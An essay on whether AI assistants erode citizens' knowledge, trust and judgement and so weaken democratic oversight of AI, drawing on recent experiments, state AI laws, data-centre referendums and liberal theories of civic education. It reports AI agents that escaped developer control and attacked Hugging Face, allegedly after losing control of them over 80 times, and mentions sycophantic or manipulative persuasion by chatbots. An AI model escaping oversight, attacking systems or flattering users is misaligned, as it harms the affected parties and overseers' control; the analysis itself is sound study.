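Loneliness harms the person who feels it, but lonely people could still cooperate, for example by obeying a hose ban. The American political scientist Robert Putnam linked social life to civic life in *Bowling Alone* (2000), arguing that taking part in social life sustains networks, reciprocity and trust. Zhang and colleagues apply this argument to AI companions. If someone spends her evenings with a chatbot, her friends lose her company too.

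In Putnam's argument, some social ties are more useful than others. He distinguished ties within a close group from ties between people who differ, and a person can be devoted to her sister while distrusting everyone on the next street. In Britain, faster broadband reduced volunteering and involvement in political parties but left friendships intact, so researchers can't judge civic life from friendships alone. More contact may not even raise trust, because someone whose neighbour never returns a borrowed ladder learns to be careful.

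No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly measured whether using AI changes people's trust in strangers. Researchers could do this fairly easily by repeating the experiment by Zhao and colleagues and asking participants, before and after, whether most people can be trusted. Participants could also play a trust game, in which they get $10 and can pass any of it to a stranger. The researchers triple whatever is passed on, and the stranger decides how much to give back. Someone who expects fair treatment will pass on more. Two weeks may be too short to change a belief that people form over many years, so the researchers should also follow some participants for much longer.

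### Messages that people think a machine wrote

AI could also affect trust by changing what people think of the political messages they receive. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested this with 1,800 people in Britain in February 2026 and 1,800 in the United States in March. Each person named an issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to contact them. The contact would come from either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and would aim either to inform or to persuade.

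The table shows how much each feature changed people's answers, in points on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | AI instead of a human, US | AI instead of a human, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| Feels like a threat to freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Acceptable | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
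| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Would avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Thinks worse of the organisations involved | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

People disapproved of the use of AI about as much as they disapproved of attempts to persuade them, and they blamed the organisations behind it. But they were just as willing to talk to the chatbot as to a person. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot, so AI may reach some citizens whom canvassers don't. Disapproval doesn't necessarily stop people from acting on what an AI tells them, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with chatbots got more people to sign a real petition.

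Jungherr and Rauchfleisch tested reactions to a description and measured trust in organisations, so their results may not apply to real conversations or to trust in fellow citizens. Suspicion may well spread to individuals, though. *Social Media Clones* (2025) cites research in which people mistrusted Airbnb profiles they thought AI had written, and trusted email writers less after learning that AI had helped them.

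Suspicion is worst for people who did the work themselves. Suppose 50 residents care a great deal about the library and 400 care a little. When a letter to the council takes an hour to write, 40 of the first group and 10 of the second send one, so 80% of the 50 letters come from people who care a great deal. When an assistant can write the letter in a minute, 45 of the first group and 180 of the second send one, so the council gets 225 letters and that share falls to 20%.

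A sensible councillor will give each letter less weight than before, including one that a pensioner spent an hour writing by hand. Nobody has lied, and the council has heard from people it used to miss. But Ruth can no longer tell from the letters who would give up a Saturday for the library, and she needs to know that before she starts a campaign.

### Petitions without campaigners

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) makes a similar argument about direct democracy, in which citizens can force a public vote on a law by collecting enough signatures. Altman thinks such votes can act as safety valves for public discontent. AI makes them cheaper and more frequent by drafting laws, organising supporters and tailoring messages to each voter. But Altman argues that it also threatens the deliberation, civil society and trust that made these votes legitimate.

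The essay illustrates this with a fictional European country in 2029. An AI system funded by hidden backers drafts an initiative to deport undocumented migrants and collects the signatures in days, which would once have taken activists years. Fake citizens argue for it online in perfect local dialect, and it passes with 58% of the vote. Altman proposes watermarks on AI content, independent audits and AI platforms run in the public interest, so that AI helps citizens deliberate instead of producing automated plebiscites.

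Much of the harm in this story comes from deception, which the proposed remedies might reduce. The argument is more relevant here if every supporter is real and every message is true. A Swiss popular initiative, for example, needs 100,000 signatures within 18 months. To collect them by hand, organisers have to recruit volunteers to stand outside shops and argue with passers-by. By the day of the vote, they know which volunteers are reliable. Tocqueville thought that people learned to act together in this way, and the association can take up another cause afterwards. An assistant that found 100,000 willing signatories in a weekend would bring about the same vote without creating the association.

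How much would be lost depends on how campaigns work now. In California, campaigns commonly pay firms to collect signatures, so the number of signatures may reflect a campaign's money more than its volunteers. Cheap AI might help a tenants' group that could never afford such a firm. Altman is surely right that participation can grow while its value as a sign of commitment shrinks, but an invented scenario can't show how often this will happen. It would help to compare how many volunteers initiatives had before and after campaigns began using AI.

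### When people trust AI more than officials

Ruth's assistant answers at midnight, never loses her file and explains the parking rules more clearly than the council's website does. If she comes to trust it more than the council on parking rules, she may be right to. Officials have no claim to trust they haven't earned, and losing some trust may lead a council to improve its website.

The comparison becomes unfair when it covers the council's other work. Suppose that 100 pairs of neighbours bring disputes over fences and trees to the council, and it decides every one correctly. If only one side can win each dispute, 100 people will be disappointed. The assistants don't have to settle the disputes. They have helped all 200 people make their case and may have pleased every one of them. A survey of these people would probably find more trust in AI than in the council, even though the council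 made no mistakes.

International surveys that ask people how much they trust chatbots and how much they trust officials are hard to interpret unless they specify the task. Someone can reasonably trust an AI more to summarise a budget and still want elected councillors to decide what goes in it. A shift in trust from officials to AI would be a mistake if people concluded from good summaries that AI should make the decision, or that officials must be dishonest because they often say no. The shift could be justified if officials really were slow, careless or corrupt. Researchers could check whether it is justified by comparing changes in trust with independent records, such as how many of a council's decisions courts overturn.

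### An AI that raised trust in elections

AI can also defend trust in institutions. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,432 registered American voters in the last days before the 2024 presidential election. Most talked to a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and the rest read an article written by GPT-4o. Some got material explaining why certain rumours about voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls were false, while the others got material on voting plans and the voting rights of people with criminal convictions. Everyone then read published articles that spread the rumours.

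The warnings lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10 immediately, and by 0.20 about a week after the election. They also lowered belief in rumours that the material hadn't mentioned, by nearly half a point both times. The article worked about as well as the chatbot, although too few people read it for the researchers to rule out a small difference.

Confidence that the country would count its votes accurately rose by 0.16 points, and it rose most among Republicans, who had started out least confident. After the election, the effect was down to 0.08 points, which could easily have been due to chance. The warnings did not significantly change people's confidence in the count of their own ballot or their county's ballots.

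The chatbot followed the researchers' script, whereas a personal assistant might discuss election rumours only if its user asked, and a sycophantic one might agree that the vote was rigged. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that talking to AI about politics must lower trust in institutions, though it did not measure trust in other voters.

The election changed confidence far more than the AI did. Once Republicans knew that their candidate had won, their confidence relative to other voters' rose by about a point. Linegar and colleagues call this the winner effect, and earlier studies had also found it. Liberal oversight depends more on the losers, who have to accept the result and keep taking part. A week after the election, the researchers could detect little effect of the warnings on either side's confidence.

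## Whether weaker civic capacities would weaken oversight of AI

Citizens could know less, argue less and trust each other less without losing control of their officials and companies. Most drivers don't understand engines, but they can hear when something is wrong and pay a mechanic to fix it. The argument about AI works only if oversight depends more on civic capacities than driving does on understanding engines. Its first premise is that oversight requires a certain level of these capacities, and its last is that losing them would affect the institutions that have to correct AI. Either premise could be false even if assistants weaken everyone's civic capacities.

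### Knowing only that things are going badly

*Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib's defence of markets and democracy for a far future with very advanced AI, suggests that oversight needs very little competence from voters. Sceptics have long said that voters are rationally ignorant, meaning that studying policy isn't worth their effort. Goldstein and Salib reply that voters need only notice that things are going badly and vote out the people in charge; they don't have to recognise the best policy in advance.

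Ruth doesn't need to know how to run a bus network, for example. If her bus is late every morning, she can vote against the council, and the next council has a good reason to find out what went wrong. The town can correct the mistake even if no voter could have drawn up a better timetable.

Goldstein and Salib also use selectorate theory, which explains leaders' behavior by how many people's support they need to stay in power. A dictator who depends on a few hundred generals and officials can buy their loyalty with houses and cars. A leader who needs half of all voters can't afford to bribe them all, so it is cheaper to provide roads and schools that everyone can use. This incentive depends more on how many people a leader has to please than on how clever those people are, although they do have to notice whether they got the roads and schools.

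Large electorates can also make up for weak judgement. Suppose that 10,001 people vote on whether to remove a bad council, and that each has only a 51% chance of judging it correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. With a 55% chance each, the majority would be right practically every time, so a fall in individual competence from 55% to 51% would lower the majority's accuracy by only about two percentage points.

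The result changes if people share a mistake. Suppose 500 of these voters get the same wrong idea, perhaps from the same AI model, and all vote to keep the council. If the other 9,501 each have a 55% chance of being right, the majority is still almost certain to remove it. If they each have a 51% chance, the probability that the majority removes it is less than one in a thousand. Competence that seems unnecessary in an ordinary election can therefore protect a town when many voters make the same mistake.

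Goldstein and Salib expect the case for pooling voters' knowledge to weaken for a different reason. They expect new technology to make individual predictions very accurate. But if most voters got their advice from a few systems, they would share those systems' remaining mistakes.

### Specialists who watch on citizens' behalf

Ruth doesn't inspect aircraft either, but she flies safely because other people do. Much oversight of AI works the same way. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. The news site The Paypers describes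 both laws in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models, starting in 2028.

These laws require nothing of ordinary voters. If Ruth became half as good at judging public questions, an auditor in Chicago would still find the same faults. This is a strong reply to the first premise. It is perhaps better than the reply about voters, because a good auditor can find a problem before anything goes wrong.

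But specialists have only the powers that politicians give them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft bill, written by a Democrat and a Republican, that would override state AI laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions against harm (a duty of care) and let the federal government block unsafe models. Someone who wants strict oversight might reasonably support the Senate draft and oppose the House one, but a voter who knows only that things are going badly couldn't tell them apart.

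Specialists can also defend their own powers. In late 2025, Congress considered overriding state AI laws through a provision in the annual defence bill, where few voters would look for it. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) announced a letter against it from 36 state attorneys general of both parties. But voters in most US states elect their attorney general, so how long these officials keep opposing such measures depends partly on whether voters care.

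Oversight may therefore need a great deal of competence from a few thousand people and only some attention and goodwill from everyone else, which is much less than the first premise might suggest. But those few thousand went to the same schools as everyone else and have AI assistants too, so their competence could also weaken. The auditors whom Buijsman and colleagues mention were specialists, and they did worse after years of relying on support software.

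### A break-in and a slow decline

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and was testing them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

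This case suits Goldstein and Salib's argument well. People don't have to understand AI agents to see that one company's software shouldn't break into another's computers. The state sued within about four months, using general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance that are older than OpenAI, and ordinary voters had to do almost nothing.

Even so, noticing the attack took some skill. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and has answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, outsiders can miss even sudden incidents when no competent victim reports them.

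A slow harm is much harder to notice. Suppose that children in Ruth's county gradually get worse at solving problems unaided, because assistants do more and more of their practice. Their average score on an unaided test falls by one point a year, but chance also moves each year's average up or down by about three points (one standard deviation). The probability that a parent who compares two results *k* years apart will see a fall is

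*Φ(k ÷ 4.24)*

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value, and 4.24 is the typical difference that chance alone produces between two results (3 × √2). A parent who compares this year with last year sees a fall 59% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. After a four-year council term the figure is 83%, and after twenty years the fall is almost impossible to miss. By then five councils may have held office, and voting out the fifth would mostly punish people for what the other four did.

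The parent will see even this only if the test has stayed the same for twenty years, because people can't notice a slow decline when the standard falls with performance. If examiners adjust grades each year so that the same share of pupils pass, the published results stay flat. Homework marks might even rise, as they did among the Chinese students whose exam marks fell.

Voters have the same difficulty with their own judgement, since someone who has forgotten what a good councillor does may be content with a bad one. A voter might also see the children's decline but be unable to vote against it, because every party wants assistants in schools.

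A defender of Goldstein and Salib could reply that democracies don't rely on voters to detect slow harms. Scientists measured climate change, for example, which voters could not have measured themselves. This is a good reply as far as detection goes. But Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives fossil fuels and climate change as examples of risks that people may recognise only much later, or only once a technology is deeply entrenched. Slow harms then demand more of voters than sudden ones do, because voters have to make real sacrifices to prevent a harm they mostly know about from experts, and they need to trust those experts and be able to tell them from impostors.

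### When institutions stop needing people

Citizens might also lose their influence while keeping all their abilities. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments serve people partly because people can vote and protest, and partly because governments can't function without them. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers and police officers to carry out orders they might refuse, and officials to apply the law using their own judgement. This dependence is easy to overlook because every government so far has had it.

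As AI takes over this work, a government has less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Competition makes this shift hard to stop, because countries and companies that insist on using people may fall behind. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to work out which laws to pass and how to write them, and the laws might become too complex for citizens to criticise. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, which gets its money from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people, and so can ignore them more easily.

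Suppose a government raises £80 of every £100 from people's wages and spending, and £20 from taxes on AI companies. A general strike that halves wages and spending costs it £40. If AI companies later provide £80 and people provide £20, the same strike costs it only £10. A company that pays half of the AI taxes could then threaten to withhold £40. Ruth may still judge and organise as well as she ever did, but the government has less reason to listen to her.

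Redistribution could make people richer without restoring their influence. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government more than it depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people who have lost influence over the economy have to rely on their influence over the state, and that influence is also weakening.

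Goldstein and Salib think this argument misapplies the idea of a rentier state. In the economist Hazem Beblawi's account, such a state gets most of its income from abroad and needs only a few people to collect it, like a Gulf state that owns its oil and sells it to foreigners. A government that taxes privately owned AI at home still depends on the owners, who could refuse to pay or stop production. If redistribution helped ordinary people buy shares in AI, the government would depend on them too. Goldstein and Salib also point to Norway, whose government has a large oil income but remains responsive. It needs voters' consent and private companies' help to extract the oil.

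They add that narrow ownership might not matter much as long as elections work. If one private company owned all the AI, a majority could easily vote to tax it heavily or take it over, because its owners would have very few votes.

The point about owners is correct, but it doesn't help Ruth unless she is an owner. In the invented budget, a large AI company gains the leverage that workers lose. The point about votes is stronger, but Goldstein and Salib accept that AI could threaten elections. In an interview summarised by the research organisation Forethought, they discuss how AI that can do most human work might make autocracy more competitive. A ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers would no longer need a coalition of people. Norway was also a stable democracy before it found oil, so its example may show only that strong institutions can survive such an income. If citizens have to protect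 elections before a ruler stops needing their support, they need to notice the danger early. That takes more competence than voting out a council because its buses are late.

Losing influence could also make people less capable. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that governments invested in public education partly because they needed educated workers. A government that no longer needs them has less reason to pay for schools, and people who expect AI to do a job have less reason to learn it. Becoming less capable could in turn reduce people's influence, since citizens who can't follow a change in the tax system won't defend the influence that system gives them.

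### Whether people would resist

Jedlička objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts describe a society sliding towards disaster almost without opposition. They include plenty of feedback that makes things worse, such as companies using their wealth to win favourable laws, but none that would slow the process. People have often organised to resist new technology. English textile workers known as Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters struck for rules on the use of AI.

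People also react to what they expect. If enough citizens believe that AI will take away their influence, they may organise and prevent it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions are strong enough to redirect AI development. Reactions will also differ between countries. The European Union, for example, may absorb job losses better than the United States because it has stronger social protection. A loss of influence that is both worldwide and permanent therefore looks less likely than Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

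This criticism is fair, though resistance often fails. Jedlička notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and warns that people's luck in escaping earlier technological traps doesn't guarantee they will escape this one.

People also use civic capacities to resist. To hold a strike, writers have to run a union, argue over its demands and trust each other not to go back to work early. Jedlička's criticism, which is strong against a theory in which people keep these abilities, is therefore weaker against one in which they lose them. It still has some force there, because people may start to resist long before they have lost much. But Jedlička expects resistance partly because people push back when they feel that something restricts their freedom, and an assistant that does whatever Ruth asks will rarely make her feel that.

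### How to tell lost ability from lost leverage

A loss of ability and a loss of leverage would look much the same at first, because either would leave citizens with less effect on what governments and companies do. The table suggests some ways to tell them apart.

| Evidence | If people have lost ability | If people have lost leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided tests of judging officials' records | Scores fall | Scores hold steady |
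| Elections after a clear failure | Voters keep the officials responsible | Voters remove them, but policy stays the same |
| Public hearings on AI projects | Few people come, or they can't explain what they want | People come with good arguments, and officials ignore them |
| Strikes and boycotts | Organisers can't get enough people to join | Many people join, but the work goes on without them |

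Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of human influence, including AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the complexity of legislation, and how much elections and other democratic procedures affect outcomes. The last is the most useful here, but only alongside a test of what citizens can do unaided, because if votes stop affecting policy, researchers still need to know whether citizens voted badly or voted well and had no effect.

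Towns with data centres could help test whether oversight depends on residents' leverage or their ability. Suppose one data centre accounts for 60% of a town's property tax, while residents use AI assistants about as much as people elsewhere. If leverage matters, the council would listen to residents less than it did before the data centre arrived. If ability matters, councils would become less accountable where residents delegate a lot to AI, whether or not the town has a data centre. Towns that attract data centres differ from others in many ways, so researchers should compare each one with a town that the company nearly chose instead.

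### What voters did about data centres

On data centres, American voters in 2026 showed little sign of having lost either ability or leverage. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they favoured limits in 40 of the 41 local measures decided on 3 November. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of certain developments, including data centres. Earlier in the year, voters had favoured limits in all six local measures on data centres. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose to restrict future data centres by about two to one, although President Trump backed the project already planned there (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). Monterey Park voted for a ban by 10,321 to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently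 ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

The November voters seem to have understood what they were voting on. To favour limits, they had to approve 27 measures and reject 13, so they weren't simply approving or rejecting everything on the ballot. Some of the measures were quite detailed. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Perry, also in Ohio, requires developers of very large data centres to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks.

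None of this shows that the voters were right. Data centres can bring jobs, investment and tax revenue, and people in Harwood may have thought about the question as carefully as people in Grove City. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding. Many reached the ballot in places where opponents had already organised, so the measures are not a random sample of American opinion.

Residents have unusual leverage over data centres, because a company can't build one without land and permission. They have much less leverage over how a company trains and tests its models. A company that Monterey Park turns away can build elsewhere and train the same model there.

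These votes also can't show what decades of AI use might do. Nearly all the voters grew up before AI assistants became common, and even a 20-year-old was about 16 when ChatGPT appeared. If AI mainly harms small children, as Italian entertainment television seems to have done, most of its effect on elections is still to come, because children who were under ten when ChatGPT appeared will not start voting until about 2031.

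### Harms that are harder to see than a building

People who voted against data centres were mostly worried about things they could see, hear or find on a bill. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists water, electricity and land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on local grids. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds concerns about local control and the speed of expansion. Trapnell also cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres. Ohio's Sherrod Brown made data centres a central issue in his successful US Senate campaign and called his opponent "the face of data centers".

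Congress seemed to respond to the same worries. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in September that the only action on AI Congress could plausibly take before the midterms was a fairly weak measure on electricity costs, although some people were warning that AI threatened humanity's existence. This fits the idea that politicians act on harms voters notice, but Congress may also have found electricity costs easier to agree on.

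Democracies have also acted on some harms that are much harder to see. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida's Attorney General accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. The laws in California, New York and Illinois deal with dangers that most voters have never experienced.

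But these responses suit harms with an identifiable victim or a clear start date. A family can sue over an injured child, and a company can report an incident within 72 hours because it knows when the incident began. A gradual loss of civic judgement has no clear start, so a company could obey every reporting rule and never mention it. Nobody is likely to sue over it either, because a voter who has become a slightly worse judge of councillors might not notice the change and would find it hard to prove.

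Researchers could measure how much visibility matters by randomly assigning voters to read about one of two harms of equal size. One group would read that an AI project will add £50 a year to every household's electricity bill. The other would read that AI use in schools will lower children's later earnings, at a cost equivalent to £50 a year for each household. If voters demanded much stronger action on the electricity bill, officials would have less reason to act on slow harms even when experts had measured them well. The researchers should also ask whether people believed each estimate, because a weak response to the second harm could reflect doubt about the experts rather than indifference to the children.

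## Whether a liberal society may cultivate civic capacities

Ruth's town can act before there is proof that AI weakens civic capacities. Her assistant could ask what she thinks before it tells her anything. The schools could have pupils compare candidates without AI, and the council could hold hearings where residents have to answer each other themselves. But an assistant that only follows Ruth's wishes may let her capacities fade, while one that trains her to be a good citizen relies on someone else's idea of what that means.

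The political theorist William Galston describes a more general form of this dilemma in *Expressive liberty, moral pluralism, political pluralism*. Liberal democracies depend on cultural and moral conditions that they cannot take for granted, he writes, but they must also leave people free to live by their own understanding of what gives life meaning. A government that protects those conditions may restrict that freedom.

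### What liberals would allow

Many liberals think a government should be neutral between ways of life, so it shouldn't favour an activist's life over a monk's. Strict neutrality could rule out teaching people that they ought to follow politics. In *Liberal Purposes* (1991), Galston lists three common doubts about public civic education. Institutions may work well enough without it, there may be no single version that suits families who disagree about how to live, and any single version may violate somebody's conscience.

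Rawls wanted schools to teach a short list of civic virtues, but not to promote independence as an ideal for the whole of life. He thought children should learn their constitutional rights, including that leaving a religion is not a crime (Gingell and Winch, *Liberal Democracy*), and should become what he called reasonable. In *Civic Education*, Edenberg divides reasonableness into respecting others as free and equal, accepting that conscientious people can weigh the same evidence and disagree, and defending basic political decisions with reasons that others could accept. Edenberg would drop the last requirement from civic education because it is too demanding for a state that wants to include people of many faiths.

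By this standard, a school could teach Ruth's children that Tom may be honest and well informed and still want the library's money spent on buses, but not that a life of questioning everything is better than a life of faith. The philosophers Amy Gutmann and Eamonn Callan doubt that schools can separate these lessons, since a girl who learns to question the council's reasons can question her parents' religion in the same way.

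Galston thinks a state may teach what its stability requires, because everyone who benefits from that stability owes something towards maintaining it. Brighouse (1998), in *Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy*, quotes Galston's list of virtues, which includes the ability to judge candidates' talent and character and to evaluate officials' performance, an ability very close to civic competence. But Galston denies that liberal principles have to govern every private group. In a debate recorded in Pew Research Center's *Value Pluralism and the Challenges of Freedom* (2002), he defended the right of churches and the Boy Scouts to run themselves by rules that a government could not adopt.

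In the same debate, the political theorist Stephen Macedo complained that Galston's strong presumption in favour of such groups gave their claims too much weight. In *Multiculturalism and the Religious Right*, Macedo applies this argument to schools by discussing the court case *Mozert v. Hawkins*. In 1983, fundamentalist Christian families in Tennessee objected to schoolbooks that presented many religious views evenhandedly. They asked only that their children be excused from the reading lessons, but the school board refused, and a federal appeals court eventually upheld its decision. One judge held that mere exposure to ideas could not violate religious freedom. Macedo concedes that the lessons made it harder for these parents to pass on their faith, but he supports such lessons because he thinks a constitutional order has to shape citizens as well as set up institutions. He considers a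 policy neutral enough if its justification doesn't depend on anyone's religion, even if its effects fall more heavily on some believers.

Mill went further in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he wrote that we should judge a government partly by "what it makes of the citizens, and what it does with them". He imagined a despot who managed public affairs perfectly, and argued that the people would still become passive because they had nothing to decide. A council that ran excellent services while its residents forgot how to run anything would partly fail this test. Mill's argument also gives us reason to worry about a perfect assistant, although Ruth, unlike the despot's subjects, can overrule hers.

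Even liberals who mainly want to prevent cruelty and abuses of power ask certain virtues of citizens. Douglass and Hall (2025) argue in *Judith Shklar's Ethos of Skeptical Vigilance* that the political theorist's cautious liberalism calls for rational empathy, wariness of state power, tolerance and being a good loser. A resident who accepts losing the vote on the library but watches the council closely would show at least two of these virtues.

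### A school, a state and an AI company

None of these texts is about AI, but their arguments extend fairly naturally to AI assistants. The table shows roughly what each position would allow.

| Position | A school | A state | An AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict neutrality | Teach how government works, without praising active citizenship | Keep public records open and protect free speech | Offer civic training only to users who ask for it |
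| Rawls | Teach rights and fair cooperation | Support political virtues for reasons that people of different faiths can share | Encourage fairness in political discussions, but not independence in the rest of life |
| Galston | Teach tolerance and the judgement that stability needs | Require civic lessons, but rarely interfere with private groups | Promote its own idea of citizenship openly, if users can easily go elsewhere |
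| Macedo | Expose pupils to other views even if parents object | Use funding and law to favour institutions that form citizens | Accept public conditions on products that shape citizens |
| Mill | Give pupils practice in making shared decisions | Give citizens real public work, such as jury service | Judge its product partly by what users can do afterwards |

The three columns differ because a state can punish people who refuse, so it needs the strongest justification for trying to shape them. A school teaches children whose judgement is still developing, and it cannot wait for them to consent as adults. An AI company can't punish anyone, and Ruth can cancel her subscription. But nobody elected the company, and outsiders can't easily see what it teaches, whereas the parents in Tennessee could read the books they disliked.

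A company might claim the freedom that Galston defends for churches and the Boy Scouts. The claim would be fairly strong if a church built an assistant for its own members and told them what the assistant was meant to teach. It is weaker for a general-purpose assistant, because Ruth wanted help with her council tax and did not join a cause.

AI companies also have a conflict of interest when they teach people how to judge AI companies. Brighouse argues that citizens' consent to a state means little if the state produced it, for example by putting a "loyalty drug" in the water supply. Civic education can have a similar effect, so Brighouse would allow it only if pupils also learn to examine critically the values it teaches. Similarly, if an assistant spends ten years teaching Ruth what to expect of AI companies, her approval of the company that made it is poor evidence that the company deserves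 her approval. AI companies therefore have less right than schools to teach people how to judge AI companies, even if they know more about AI.

### Settings that make an assistant ask first

Suppose Ruth can turn on a setting for elections only. When it is on, her assistant asks which candidate she prefers and why, and tells her what she has missed, before it compares the candidates. This is a milder version of Koralus's questioning agents, and it resembles the tutoring chatbot that largely prevented the loss of maths skills in the Turkish trial.

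Nobody appears to have tested how such a setting affects civic judgement over a long period. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite research in which prompting people to reflect, for example by clarifying their own view or taking an opponent's, made them more certain of their attitudes and more willing to express them. That might help a shy resident speak at a hearing, but people can become more certain without judging any better.

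Many people probably wouldn't choose the setting. In the fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, most participants who had AI said they mainly asked it for answers, not hints. Ruth might welcome the questions on Sunday evening but resent them on Monday morning. The assistant could let her commit to them until election day, while making it easy to opt out.

A setting that Ruth chooses and can switch off passes the choice-preserving test, but it passes the capacity-protecting test only if the questions keep her practised in using her own judgement. If the company turned the setting on for everyone, it would still pass the choice-preserving test, but a strict neutralist would object that the company was promoting its own ideal of a citizen. Asking new users whether they want the setting on would meet most of that objection.

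### Practice in finding agreement

Ravi and colleagues built Agora, a platform where people can practise writing policies that others can accept. An AI first interviewed 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about whether companies should hire domestic workers before foreign ones. A user then writes a policy, and a language model uses the interviews to predict how far each of the 90 would support it. The user can click on a person to hear 60 to 90 seconds of that person's recorded words, revise the policy and see how the predicted support changes. The predictions were 82% accurate when the researchers checked them against positions the interviewees had stated.

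In the experiment, 44 American university students used either this full version or one that showed how predicted support was spread but not the reasons for it. Students with the full version rated their understanding of other people at 5.60 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.72 for the others. A language model also scored the quality of the policies they wrote, using the formula

*quality = V × (S/3 + J/2 + P) ÷ 3*

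where *V* is whether the policy was a serious attempt, *S* how specific it was (up to 3), *J* how well the student justified it (up to 2) and *P* whether it acknowledged other perspectives (up to 1). The full version raised average quality from 0.35 to 0.46, which fell just short of statistical significance. Most of the gap came from *P*, which rose from 0.31 to 0.59. The policies were not significantly more specific or better justified.

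Both groups reached predicted support of roughly 70% to 75%. The students who couldn't hear people's reasons did so partly by being vague, and one described adding words to "mask the meaning" of a policy. Because Agora rewards support, it can teach people to hide a disagreement as well as to resolve one. Ravi and colleagues suggest adding feedback on the quality of the policy.

Agora gives its users more practice than the Habermas Machine does, because they write the proposals themselves. But the students had only one session of 30 to 45 minutes, so nobody knows whether the skill lasts or would help Ruth in an argument with Tom. The students were also paid $10 each, with a $50 bonus for those whose policies got the most support, so the study can't show how many people would do this unpaid. A voluntary version would pass the choice-preserving test. Agora is meant to build civic capacities,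 but nobody has yet shown that it does so outside the platform.

### Warnings about persuasion

Short warnings need much less effort from users. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such warnings on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. Some participants read a warning that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. Everyone then talked to a model that tried to change their mind about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions.

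The warnings cut the change in people's attitudes by about 48%, although this was only around 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which way the model would argue made no detectable difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally.

The researchers measured attitudes straight after the conversation, and people who saw the same warning every day might stop reading it. A more serious limitation is that these models were following someone else's instructions to work against their users' existing views, which Ruth's assistant is not doing. A warning might remind her that true statements can add up to a one-sided account, but Orchinik and Rand did not test the warning on an assistant that flatters its user.

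Warnings easily pass the choice-preserving test, because people can ignore them. They protect civic capacities if they make readers better at spotting weak arguments, but not if they just make readers resist good and bad arguments equally. The experiments can't distinguish between these effects.

### Lessons without AI

A civics class could give pupils two candidates' records and an hour to decide, without AI, which candidate had kept more promises. They would defend their answers to each other before comparing them with an AI assistant's. In another lesson they could use AI from the start, since they will use it as adults.

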